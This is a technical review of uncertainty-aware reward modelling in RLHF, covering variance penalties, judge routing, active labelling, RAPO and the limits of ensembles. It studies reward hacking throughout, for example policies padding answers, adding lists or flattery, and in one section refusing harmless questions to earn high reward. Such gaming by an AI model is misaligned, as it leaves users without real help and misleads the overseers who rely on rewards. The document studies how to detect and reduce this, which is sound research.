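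On MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer worked best. The reward model was evidently poor on these tasks, and a penalty can only partly make up for that. Typical answers may also be safer on questions with one right answer than in creative writing, where a good response can be unusual.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) gives a theoretical guarantee for choosing responses by a lower bound on their reward. With high probability, the chosen response falls short of the best one by no more than a limit that halves each time the sample size quadruples. The result relies on a large-sample approximation and on the paper's model of how raters choose. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive a penalty proportional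 to the variance instead of the standard deviation, and they warn that it helps only if the variance tracks real gaps in what the model has learned.

### Asking a stronger judge

A language model that reasons before giving a verdict often judges better than a reward model, but it is much slower. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) therefore sends a pair of responses to such a judge only when the reward model is uncertain about them.

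Their reward model reads both responses together and predicts the difference in reward, which avoids the arbitrary zero point of individual scores. They built it from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained it on about 6,800 preference pairs from HelpSteer 2. Its last layer works much like the Bayesian head. The uncertainty $u$ is 1 for a pair close to the training data and grows with distance from it. The model divides the predicted difference by $u$. If $u$ is above a threshold, they send the pair to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025.

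Xu and colleagues use only the epistemic part of the uncertainty to decide when to call a stronger judge, because the judge has nothing to correct when raters are evenly split over a pair. The judge may declare a tie, which counts as a difference of zero.

The baseline for this routing sent the same number of pairs to the judge, chosen at random. RM-Bench, the harder of the two benchmarks, has 11,943 comparisons designed to mislead reward models that favour a particular style.

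| Benchmark | Share of pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, routing by uncertainty | Accuracy, random routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RewardBench | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| RM-Bench | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

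Routing by uncertainty achieved 86% of the improvement that the judge could offer on RewardBench with 42.5% of the calls, and 69% on RM-Bench with 44.1% of the calls. Random routing achieved 36% and 45%, respectively. On RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs, the reward model and judge together reached 98.3% accuracy, higher than the reward model (95.8%) or the judge (95.5%) alone, so the two must make different mistakes.

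The flagged pairs also took the judge longer, which suggests that they were harder. When the judge was called on 24.1% of RewardBench pairs, the evaluation took 540 seconds with uncertainty-based routing and 361 seconds with random routing. Uncertainty-based routing was still faster at similar accuracy, reaching 89.2% in 245 seconds, while random routing took 541 seconds to reach 89.1%.

But random routing is a weak baseline. A stronger one would send the judge the pairs with the smallest score margins. If Xu and colleagues' reasoning is right, this would waste calls on evenly matched responses, but they didn't test it.

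Xu and colleagues also used the combined system to train policies on about 20,000 prompts, with four responses per prompt. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the policy's win rate was 28.1% without the judge, 29.8% when 18.3% of the pairs were chosen by uncertainty and sent to the judge, and 28.5% when a similar number were chosen at random. These differences are probably within the noise. In another run, sending a random 6.4% of the pairs to the judge lowered the win rate to 26.5%, although using a better judge on a few pairs should not lower it.

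That drop may also come from treating each of the judge's clear verdicts as nearly certain during training. If the developer sets the probability at 99%, for example, the corresponding reward difference is 4.6, which may be much larger than the differences the reward model usually predicts. The judge's preferences, including any mistakes, then have an outsized influence on the flagged pairs. The developer should therefore check the judge's accuracy on flagged pairs before giving its verdicts that much weight.

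### Choosing pairs for people to label

Xu and colleagues suggest that the most uncertain pairs could go to human annotators instead. Human labels are slower and more expensive than a judge's verdicts, but the developer can add them to the training data to correct the reward model on similar responses.

The best pairs to label depend on what the labels are for. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) aims to train an accurate reward model with few labels, and favours pairs with nearly equal rewards because they are the most ambiguous. However, some of these pairs contain equally good responses, so their labels are close to random.

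*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compares several selection rules for building datasets that can train both reward models and policies. For each prompt, 30 language models write responses, an ensemble of small heads estimates each response's reward and the uncertainty of that estimate, and the rule picks one pair of responses for labelling. The ensemble then learns from the new labels before the next batch.

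One rule, InfoMax, picks the pair with the widest range of plausible preference probabilities. DeltaUCB, a rule that Melikidze and colleagues introduce, picks the pair in which one response has the highest plausible probability of being preferred. With intervals of one standard deviation, the probability that a rater prefers response B to response A is between 21% and 92%, a range of 71 points. If responses C and D have means of 5.0 and 1.0 and standard deviations of 0.3, the probability that a rater prefers C is between 97% and 99%. InfoMax would choose A and B, the pair with the most uncertain prediction, while DeltaUCB would choose C and D because 99% is higher than 92%.

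Melikidze and colleagues found that DeltaUCB and a related rule that draws rewards at random from the estimated distributions gave the best datasets. They report that these datasets matched or outperformed standard ones with as little as one sixth of the labelled data. The most uncertain pairs were therefore not the most useful. A policy seems to learn more from a clear contrast between a good and a bad response, and the uncertainty estimate helps mainly by letting the rule select pairs whose contrast the model may have underestimated. A language model supplied all the labels, so the savings might differ with human annotators, who disagree more.

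*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh et al., 2026) found almost no benefit from selecting training data in online DPO, where the policy writes new responses throughout training. The method selects the prompts on which the policy's own output is most varied, then the pairs with the largest implicit reward gap. It did not reliably beat random selection, and each cycle took about 20 times as long.

The exception was Gemma-2B, a small model that sometimes collapsed during training for harmlessness. With one judge, random selection lowered its average score on general benchmarks by 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 15.9 across runs, while active selection left the score almost unchanged. Oh and colleagues tested only one method, which doesn't use reward-model variance, on models with at most 7 billion parameters.

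The two results are compatible because responses from 30 different models vary widely in quality, while responses from a single policy are more alike. With similar responses, a selection rule has less to choose from, and a random pair may be nearly as informative as a carefully chosen one. This may also explain why Gleave and Irving failed to beat random selection on summaries, if their summaries varied little in quality.

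A developer who labels uncertain pairs should also label a small random sample for calibration. The uncertain pairs are not exchangeable with ordinary ones, so rescaling the variance or running conformal calibration on them would fit the intervals to the hardest cases and make the intervals too wide for the rest.

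## Using the variance during reinforcement learning

During reinforcement learning, the policy generates thousands of new responses, and each one needs a reward immediately. Sending the responses with uncertain rewards to human raters would usually take too long, so developers account for the uncertainty in the training signal. They can lower an uncertain reward, or keep it unchanged and reduce its influence on the policy.

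| Rule | Effect on an uncertain response | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold penalty | Its reward falls if the uncertainty exceeds a threshold | Differences below the threshold don't matter |
| Mean minus a multiple of the uncertainty | Its reward falls further as the uncertainty grows | The uncertainty has the right scale |
| Worst ensemble member | It gets the lowest reward that any member gives it | At least one member recognises a bad response |
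| Smaller weight in the update | Its reward changes the policy less | The reward is as likely to be too low as too high |
| Trust region shaped by variance | Its probability changes less | Errors go both ways and each update is small |

Lowering an uncertain reward and giving it less weight have opposite effects when the reward is already low. Suppose an unusual response has a mean reward of 1.0, well below average, and a standard deviation of 1.5. A penalty lowers the reward further, so the policy learns to avoid the response more strongly, whereas a smaller weight makes it learn to avoid the response less strongly. Penalties make sense when the dangerous mistakes are overestimates. This is typical of reward hacking, because training for high rewards leads the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates and away from those it underrates.

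Taking the lowest reward in an ensemble becomes more pessimistic as the ensemble grows. If the members' rewards follow a Gaussian, the lowest of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten is 1.54 below. Arbitrary zero points can cause a larger problem. In the earlier example of three models that agreed about A and B, Model 3 gave both responses the lowest rewards only because its zero point was lower, so the rule would use only Model 3's rewards. Centring each model's rewards first avoids this.

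### The effective reward

Hahami and colleagues ask what single number should replace an uncertain reward in the usual training objective, which is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting model. Their pessimistic answer imagines an adversary who can swap the predicted reward distribution $p$ for a worse one, $Q$. The adversary pays $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $Q$ and $p$, so implausible distributions are expensive. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

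$$\tilde r = \min_Q \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, p) \Big\}$$

Setting the derivative to zero, with the constraint that probabilities add up to 1, gives $Q^*(r) \propto p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}$. This is the original distribution with extra weight on low rewards. Substituting it back gives

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

If $p$ is a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then $Q^*$ is a Gaussian with the same variance and a mean of $\mu - \sigma^2/\beta$. The adversary lowers the expected reward by $\sigma^2/\beta$ and pays $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$ to do so, which leaves

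$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

Response B has a mean of 3.6 and a standard deviation of 1.5. At $\beta = 1$, the adversary lowers the mean by 2.25 to 1.35, and adding the adversary's penalty of 1.125 gives an effective reward of 2.475. Response A has a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so its effective reward is only 0.08 below its mean.

| $\beta$ | Effective reward of A | Effective reward of B |
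|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.99 | 3.49 |
| 1.74 | 2.95 | 2.95 |
| 1 | 2.92 | 2.48 |
| 0.1 | 2.20 | −7.65 |

A scores higher than B when $\beta$ is below about 1.74. At $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty on B is 11.25, almost 19 times the gap between the two means. Errors in the variance then matter more than the means. If B's standard deviation should have been 1.0, the correct penalty would be 5.0, so overstating the standard deviation by 50% lowers B's score by an extra 6.25 points. A developer who uses this formula with a small $\beta$ has to calibrate the variance first, for example by rescaling it on held-out ratings.

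Lowering $\beta$ increases the variance's effect on the policy even faster than its effect on the reward. The best policy under the KL penalty multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor proportional to $e^{\tilde r/\beta}$, so the variance enters the exponent as $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$, and halving $\beta$ quadruples this term.

This makes some sense, because a small $\beta$ lets the policy move far from the starting model, where the reward model is more likely to be wrong. But the $\beta$ in the adversary's penalty and the $\beta$ in the KL penalty serve different purposes, and Hahami and colleagues use one value for both only for simplicity. They suggest $c\beta$ as a more general choice for the adversary, where $c$ sets the degree of pessimism. However, $c$ then has to be tuned, which their formula was supposed to avoid.

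### Three ensemble rules as special cases

Hahami and colleagues use the formula to connect three rules that Coste and colleagues introduced for ensembles. One takes the mean of the members' rewards, one takes the lowest, and one subtracts a multiple $\lambda$ of their variance from the mean. Expanding the effective reward in powers of $1/\beta$ shows the connection:

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2} - \cdots$$

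Here $\kappa_3$ is the average cubed deviation from the mean, which is positive when the distribution has a long tail of high rewards. As $\beta$ grows, every term after the first vanishes, leaving the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $Q^*$ puts all its probability on the lowest reward any member gives, which becomes the effective reward. Stopping after the second term gives the variance rule with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$, which is exact for a Gaussian.

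The approximation can be far off, as it is for the three heads from the first section. Their mean rewards of 2.0, 2.2 and 5.0 have an average of 3.07 and a variance of 1.88.

| $\beta$ | Exact effective reward | Mean minus variance over $2\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.98 | 2.97 |
| 1 | 2.47 | 2.13 |
| 0.1 | 2.10 | −6.31 |

The exact value can't fall below 2.0, the lowest reward in the ensemble. The approximation has no such limit, because a Gaussian assigns some probability to arbitrarily low rewards. It also penalizes this ensemble too much, because the outlier is a high reward and the variance would be the same if it were low. Including the $\kappa_3$ term at $\beta = 1$ raises the approximation from 2.13 to 2.43, close to the exact value of 2.47.

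The exact formula depends heavily on rare low rewards, which a small ensemble will often miss, so on average its result is too high. The variance estimate is also rough, with a typical relative error of 71% for five members. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the Gaussian version as the default for ensembles of this size. At small $\beta$, it would be sensible to cap the penalty so that the result can't fall below the lowest member's reward. Their paper is purely theoretical, so it gives no evidence that $1/(2\beta)$ trains better policies than a $\lambda$ chosen by trial and error.

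Reusing the same $\lambda$ for a different reward model is risky even if both models are equally accurate, because their rewards may be on different scales. Doubling all rewards quadruples their variances, so with a fixed $\lambda$ the penalty doubles relative to the rewards. Setting $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$ preserves the balance if the developer also doubles $\beta$, which is already necessary to keep the same KL trade-off.

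### The case for optimism

The opposite sign also has a derivation. Hahami and colleagues start from a common way of writing reinforcement learning as Bayesian inference, in which a response with reward $r$ counts as "optimal" with a probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. Averaging that probability over the reward distribution gives

$$\tilde r = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]$$

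which for a Gaussian is $\mu + \sigma^2/(2\beta)$. At $\beta = 1$, B's effective reward rises to 4.73 and A's to 3.08. The exponential gives high rewards so much weight that B's chance of being excellent outweighs its chance of being poor.

Uncertainty alone doesn't justify either a bonus or a penalty for variance. A developer who wants the highest expected reward, minus the usual KL penalty, should use the mean. If the predicted distributions were right for every response the policy might write, the variance would be irrelevant to that goal. Penalizing variance helps when the predicted means are too high for the responses that training selects, and a large variance is a useful indication of where this is happening.

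Optimism makes sense when new labels will follow. Exploration methods reward uncertainty because trying an uncertain response provides information. If B is poor, the new label corrects the reward model, and if B is excellent, the policy has found a response that a cautious method would have missed. Melikidze and colleagues' DeltaUCB rule uses this optimism to choose pairs for labelling. But most PPO and GRPO runs train against a fixed reward model, so nothing corrects an overestimate, and rewarding uncertainty would encourage the policy to keep exploiting it. A developer who alternates between training and labelling could use optimism to choose what to label and pessimism to train the policy.

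### URM with a threshold penalty

Lou and colleagues trained a policy with PPO and penalised responses whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold. As in their iterative DPO experiment, GPT-4 compared the trained policy's answers with the starting model's, scoring each from 1 to 5 on understanding of the request, helpfulness, language and safety.

Without a penalty, the trained policy won 60.2% of the comparisons, so PPO improved the policy even with unfiltered rewards. Thresholds of 10, 30 and 50 all did better, and 50, the most lenient, did best. Lou and colleagues suggest that lower thresholds leave too few acceptable responses to learn from.

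The thresholds of 30 and 50 are surprisingly high. Ratings between 0 and 4 have a variance of at most 4, so the variances of URM's five attributes should add up to no more than 20. If the experiment used that scale, the thresholds would flag only responses for which the head predicts more spread than any set of ratings could have. The most successful penalty would then affect only extreme extrapolations, which would fit the view that URM's variance is most useful for detecting text very unlike its training data. The experiment may have used a different scale, but in either case a developer shouldn't copy the number 50.

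Lou and colleagues don't give the size of the penalty or the number of training runs. They also don't compare their penalty with a stronger KL penalty, which would discourage unusual text without a variance estimate. The result is promising evidence that penalising the most uncertain responses helps, but it doesn't show how much of the gain requires a variance head.

With a variance threshold, two almost identical responses can also differ in reward by the full penalty if one is just above the threshold and the other just below. Training can therefore settle on responses barely under the threshold. In GRPO, a fixed penalty has no effect if every response in a group exceeds the threshold, because subtracting the group's mean reward cancels it.

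### PURM with an overlap penalty

Sun and colleagues subtracted $\lambda$ times PURM's overlap measure from the mean reward. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, with PPO on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. For each test prompt, GPT-4o-mini compared the policy's answer with GPT-4o's, presented in random order. For each reward model, the table gives the policy's highest win rate and the training step at which it occurred.

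| Reward model | Highest win rate | Step |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 14.6% | |
| Scalar Bradley-Terry model | 49.1% | 640 |
| Five models, mean reward | 47.0% | 896 |
| Five models, lowest reward | 50.3% | 896 |
| Five models, mean minus half the variance | 47.8% | 896 |
| Model with several variance heads | 40.7% | 832 |
| Scalar model trained on augmented data | 49.2% | 576 |
| PURM | 54.7% | 960 |

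PURM's policy improved for 320 steps longer than the scalar model's and peaked 5.6 points higher. It led the best ensemble by 4.4 points. Sun and colleagues also show examples in which the scalar model's policy refused harmless questions that PURM's policy answered. Refusing everything is a plausible form of reward hacking, since a refusal is rarely harmful and may earn a high reward.

The penalty seems to be responsible for most of the gain, since PURM without it ($\lambda = 0$) performed about as well as the scalar model. With $\lambda = 50$, the policy failed to learn a stable strategy. The reported result uses $\lambda = 10$, which subtracts at most 10 points from a reward because the overlap lies between 0 and 1.

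The comparison with the ensembles is less fair than the table suggests. Sun and colleagues tried three penalty weights for PURM but took the ensemble's weight of 0.5 from earlier work. If they didn't centre the five models' rewards, arbitrary offsets between the models may also have weakened the two rules that depend on disagreement. The table reports one peak score for each method, with no spread across training runs. Taking the peak of a noisy curve exaggerates every method's performance. If there were 500 test prompts, chance would produce differences of around 3 points between two equally good policies.

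Sun and colleagues also tried subtracting $\lambda$ times the standard deviation, and drawing each reward at random from its predicted distribution. Both worked less well than the overlap penalty. Random draws add noise to the training signal without changing its average, so their poor result is unsurprising. The standard deviation has a different scale from the overlap and needs its own tuned weight, but the published comparison of weights covers only the overlap.

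The overlap penalty works even though it can favour extreme scores, where the overlap shrinks. The comparison set may partly explain why. During PPO, Sun and colleagues calculate the overlap with up to a million of the most recent reward distributions, which probably include those for the policy's current responses as well as many older ones. The penalty may therefore work partly by discouraging the policy from converging on a narrow range of rewards. Logging the means, standard deviations and overlaps separately during training would show whether this happens.

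### UARM's smaller weights in GRPO

Pan and colleagues show how one inflated reward can distort GRPO's training signal, using four responses to a request for a brief and practical tip. The first is short and useful, and the reward model gives it 8.0. The fourth is long and repetitive, with bold text and buzzwords, and gets 20.0. The four rewards have a mean of 9.0 and a variance of about 44. GRPO standardises each reward to get an advantage, which scales the response's effect on the policy. The advantage is −0.15 for the useful response and 1.66 for the padded one, so GRPO would make the useful response less likely and the padded one much more likely.

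UARM treats the width of each response's calibrated interval as a measure of noise in its reward. If $n_i$ is the noise variance of response $i$ and $\bar n$ is the average over the group, the new advantage is

$$\tilde A_i = \frac{s^2}{s^2+n_i}\cdot\frac{r_i-\mu}{s}, \qquad s^2 = \sigma^2 - \bar n$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the group's rewards, and $s^2$ is what remains after subtracting the noise. If $s^2$ comes out negative, UARM replaces it with a tiny positive number. The first fraction is close to 1 for a reliable reward and close to 0 for a very noisy one. It is the standard factor for estimating a true value from a noisy measurement, and it moves the measurement towards the group's mean in proportion to the measurement's share of noise.

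The formula for the noise appears to contain a mistake. Pan and colleagues divide the full width of the interval by $z$, the number of standard deviations between the mean and either end. A Gaussian interval extends from $\mu - z\sigma$ to $\mu + z\sigma$, so its full width is $2z\sigma$, and $\sigma$ is the half-width divided by $z$. For a standard deviation of 1, a 90% interval is 3.29 wide and $z$ is 1.645, so the published formula gives a standard deviation of 2 and a noise variance four times too large.

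To see the consequences, suppose the padded response has a standard deviation of 6 and the other three have standard deviations of 1.

| | Useful response | Padded response |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | −0.15 | 1.66 |
| UARM with the half-width | −0.17 | 0.92 |
| UARM with the full width, as published | −0.25 | 0.17 |

The published formula suppresses the padded response more strongly, but it also increases the push against the useful response. If the padded response's standard deviation alone rose above 6.4, the estimated noise would exceed the group's total variance, and the policy would learn almost nothing from any of the four responses to the prompt. With the half-width, this would happen only above 13.

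Correcting the width doesn't make the useful response's advantage positive, because UARM still subtracts the ordinary group mean of 9.0, which the padded response inflated. Weighting each reward by one over its noise variance would lower the mean to about 5.5, and the useful response's reward would then be above it.

UARM's intervals widen when raters disagree, so the method also gives less weight to divisive responses, even when their predicted medians are accurate. Pan and colleagues write that the method becomes ordinary GRPO when every response has the same noise. In that case the advantages keep the same proportions, but they all shrink by a factor of $s/\sigma$. If noise makes up half the group's variance, updates are about 29% smaller.

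Pan and colleagues report less reward hacking and better alignment in their abstract, but they do not train a policy in their experiments. The four-response case illustrates the idea but is not evidence that it works in practice.

### A trust region shaped by reward variance

A trust region limits how far one update can move the policy. The usual limit doesn't depend on how reliable the rewards are. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee and colleagues make it more expensive to change the probability of a response whose reward is uncertain. If $d_i$ is the change in the probability of response $i$, the update solves

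$$\max_d \sum_i r_i d_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \sigma_i^2 d_i^2 \le \varepsilon, \quad \sum_i d_i = 0$$

The second constraint keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. As long as no probability reaches zero, the solution is

$$d_i \propto \frac{r_i - c}{\sigma_i^2}, \qquad c = \frac{\sum_j r_j/\sigma_j^2}{\sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2}$$

where $c$ is an average of the rewards that gives reliable ones more weight. This is the weighted mean that would have fixed the sign in the UARM example.

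With only two responses, the trust region's shape makes no difference, because any probability one gains must come from the other. Suppose a policy is equally likely to choose A, B or a third response, C, which has a reward of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Without the variances, C loses probability, 85% of which goes to B and 15% to A. With the variances, 14% goes to B and 86% to A. B's higher reward still counts in its favour, but it has much less influence on the policy.

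Banerjee and colleagues define risk as the chance that an update produces a policy no better than the starting one under the true reward. They prove that this trust region has the lowest risk of any that limits a weighted sum of squared changes. The proof assumes that the rewards equal the true values plus Gaussian noise with a known covariance, and that the update is small. This definition of risk treats a tiny improvement the same as a large one.

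They illustrate the result with three options, where the worst option has the most uncertain estimate. The policy starts by choosing each option equally often. In 1,000 simulated sets of estimates, ignoring the variances gave the policy a 39% chance of ending up worse than it started, and using them gave it a 0.15% chance. The 0.15% can't be a simple count, since that would be 1.5 simulations out of 1,000, but the difference is clearly large.

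In their larger simulations, the benefit depended on how much the variances differed and how well the method estimated them. When all the variances were equal, the two methods were identical. When the largest variance could be 50 times the smallest, the risk was 3.4% without the variances and 0.8% with their exact values. Estimating the variances from five ensemble members raised the risk to 2.3%, and estimating them from three raised it to 5.2%, which was worse than ignoring the variances. An ensemble the size of URME may therefore be too small for this method.

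An earlier method from the same group shows why $c$ matters. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee and colleagues weight the KL penalty by the reward variance and state that the best policy multiplies each starting probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/(\beta\sigma^2)}$. The correct solution first subtracts a constant from $r$. Without it, the result depends on the arbitrary zero point of the rewards. At $\beta = 1$, the exponents are 18.75 for A and 1.6 for B, which strongly favours A, but subtracting 5 from both rewards changes them to −12.5 and −0.62, which strongly favours B.

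That paper reports experiments with GPT-2, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Mistral-7B, with 80 ordinary and 80 variance-aware policies trained for each combination of language model and reward model. Returns varied less among the variance-aware policies. However, the algorithm as written multiplies the KL penalty by the variance, so any variance above 1 strengthens the penalty. Some of the reward models gave a range of scores on a scale from 1 to 100. A range of 20 points corresponds to a variance of 33, which would hold the policy very close to its starting point. Policies that barely move will have similar returns whether or not the variance identifies unreliable rewards.

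### Risk-aware policy optimisation on language models

The exact trust region doesn't work for full language models because the probability of a whole response is the product of hundreds of token probabilities, which is often too small for a computer's usual number format. Banerjee and colleagues therefore keep PPO's ordinary KL penalty and replace the reward with $(r-c)/\sigma^2$. This method, which they call risk-aware policy optimization (RAPO), no longer guarantees the lowest possible risk.

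They measured how much risk this compromise adds on 512 prompts with 16 candidate responses each, a setting small enough to calculate the exact solution. An ensemble of 20 heads on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model supplied the rewards and variances, and a separate reward model trained on human preferences stood in for the true reward. When the starting policy chose every candidate equally often, RAPO matched the lowest possible risk of 23.5%, compared with 29.2% for ordinary rewards under the KL penalty. When the starting policy was 20 times as likely to choose its most probable candidate as its least probable one, the risks were 23.4% for the exact method, 27.3% for RAPO and 31.8% for ordinary rewards.

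Banerjee and colleagues then trained two language models with PPO. In each run, they used one of the 20 heads as the reward and calculated the variance from the other 19, so the reward head did not influence the estimate of its own reliability. They saved a checkpoint every 250 steps and took the last one within a given KL distance of the starting model. The table shows how often the separate reward model scored that checkpoint no higher than the starting model on 128 held-out prompts.

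| Model and method | KL limit 0.5 | KL limit 2 | KL limit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, ordinary PPO | 15.5% | 20.2% | 37.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B, variance penalty | 15.7% | 20.3% | 37.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B, RAPO | 14.8% | 18.7% | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary PPO | 27.7% | 47.2% | 64.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, variance penalty | 26.7% | 46.2% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RAPO | 7.0% | 5.8% | 4.7% |

On Pythia, RAPO made little difference when the policy was near the starting model and helped more as the policy moved away. On Qwen, its advantage was large at every distance. However, the reward models were weak, with the average head agreeing with the human preference on only 58.6% of held-out pairs. This helps explain why ordinary PPO so often made Qwen worse, and RAPO would have less damage to prevent with a better reward model.

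The variance penalty barely changed the results, but Banerjee and colleagues tested only a mild version on the language models, with $\lambda = 0.1$. In Hahami and colleagues' formula, this corresponds to $\beta = 5$, which would subtract only about 0.23 from response B's reward, too little to reverse its lead over A. A stronger penalty might have done better, although in the simulations, raising $\lambda$ to 1 made the risk higher than it was when the variances were ignored. Those simulations draw the true rewards and the variances independently, so an uncertain response is no worse on average than a reliable one. This assumption puts the penalty at an unfair disadvantage, because the penalty lowers rewards that are just as likely to be too low as too high.

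The number of runs behind the Qwen figures is unclear. The description of the experiment gives 18 to 20 samples for each distance, but a table lists 60 to 69. The published risks don't match either count exactly. For example, no whole number of failures out of 18 or 60 gives 27.7%. A risk near 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points with 20 samples and about 6 with 64. RAPO's lead on Qwen is large compared with either error, but its lead on Pythia at the two shorter distances in the table could easily be chance.

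Smaller ensembles increased RAPO's risk on Qwen. At a KL limit of 8, it was 4.7% with 20 heads, 10.7% with ten and 14.5% with five. But ordinary PPO, which doesn't use the variance, also became riskier, rising from 64.3% to 74.0%, so some of RAPO's increase must come from other differences between the experiments, such as which heads supplied the rewards.

RAPO's scores also depend on how the developer centres the rewards. The theory has a separate $c$ for each prompt, but the PPO runs draw only one response per prompt, so Banerjee and colleagues use one value for the whole batch. Differences between prompts can then look like differences in the quality of the responses. Every response to an easy prompt may get a high reward, for example, and dividing by the variance magnifies that offset most where the ensemble agrees. GRPO already samples several responses to each prompt, so a developer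 could avoid the problem by calculating $c$ within each group. The scores could then replace GRPO's usual advantages without also being divided by the group's standard deviation.

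## Errors the variance does not reveal

Penalties, smaller weights and variance-shaped trust regions can protect a policy from a wrong reward only if that reward has high variance. Some wrong rewards have low variance, and training can steer a policy towards them. High variance can also be harmless, because it may only reflect differences in people's preferences.

### Biases that every head learns

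Suppose raters slightly prefer long answers, whatever the content. Every head trained on their judgements learns to give long answers a bonus. The bonus is similar across heads, so the variance between their predictions stays low. A variance head doesn't predict a wide spread either, because the raters agree with each other. More data with the same bias makes the problem worse, because the uncertainty falls while the bias remains. For example, 100 biased comparisons lower the uncertainty of the Bayesian head in *RewardUQ* as much as 100 sound ones, because that uncertainty doesn't depend on which answers the raters chose.

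*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* splits each model's error into a part $c$ that all models share and a part $u$ of its own. If the parts are independent, an ensemble of $J$ models has

$$\text{error variance of the mean} = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{average disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

Suppose the errors of five reward models each combine a shared part with variance 1 and an independent part with variance 0.1. The error of their mean prediction has a variance of 1.02, but the expected variance among their predictions, which measures disagreement, is only 0.08. If the models instead have no shared error and the independent part has variance 1, the error variance is 0.2 and the disagreement is 0.8. The second ensemble is far more accurate even though its models disagree ten times as much.

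No statistic computed from the scores alone can detect error that all the models share. If every model gives long answers an extra point, the scores are the same whether long answers are a point better or every model overrates them by a point. The paper proves this in general, so a developer needs outside evidence about quality or further assumptions to detect shared error.

### Shared reward hacks in ensembles

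Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained policies against such ensembles in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. Some of their five-member ensembles combined models from different pretraining runs, and others combined models that differed only in the fine-tuning seed. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarising news articles without factual errors.

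In best-of-n sampling on the Reddit task, with reward models of the largest size, the chosen summaries beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble of fine-tuning seeds and 90% with an ensemble of pretraining runs, as judged by a larger reward model. Subtracting the standard deviation from the ensemble's mean reward made little difference, and the plain mean usually performed best or close to it, so most of the benefit came from averaging.

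Eisenstein and colleagues identified five behaviors that policies learned during reinforcement learning even when the reward came from an ensemble of reward models with different pretraining runs.

| Task | Change in the policy's responses | Pattern in the preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | About half contain lists | About 8% of preferred and rejected answers contain lists |
| Reddit summaries | Twice as long | Preferred summaries are slightly longer |
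| Reddit summaries | Twice as much copied text | Preferred summaries copy slightly more |
| News summaries | Much shorter | No preference data used |
| News summaries | Far fewer numbers | No preference data used |

The lists are the most worrying case because raters showed no preference for them, so a developer who searched the data for biases would have missed this one. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy moved into regions where all the reward models make the same errors when extrapolating.

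Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, have since proved a matching result for the best policy under a KL penalty. As a developer averages more reward models from the same training process, the policy's true reward converges to what it would be if the policy were optimized against the process's average reward model. If that average is biased, the limit is biased too. The proof covers the plain mean, but not a mean with a variance penalty.

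A small direct test in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* found no clear benefit from a penalty. Five reward models scored 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Selecting answers by the penalised score gave a correct answer on 13 problems, compared with 12 for the plain mean. The language model that wrote the answers solved only about 3% of the problems, so the test could have missed a moderate benefit.

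### Biases in newer reward models

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested four reward models built on different Gemma and Llama models but trained on the same preference data. They rewrote answers to add length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness while changing as little else as possible, then asked three people to judge each pair. The models' preferences differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs, and on more than half of the pairs testing jargon and vagueness. Using different base models evidently doesn't remove a bias that the shared data may have caused.

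A modest skew in the data can change the policy a lot. When only one of two training responses had a list, raters chose the one with the list 65.5% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that corresponds to a reward bonus of 0.64. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of using a list by $e^{6.4}$, or about 600. If nothing else differs, a policy that starts with lists in 8% of its answers ends with them in 98%. Every head can learn the same bonus, so the variance needn't rise at any point.

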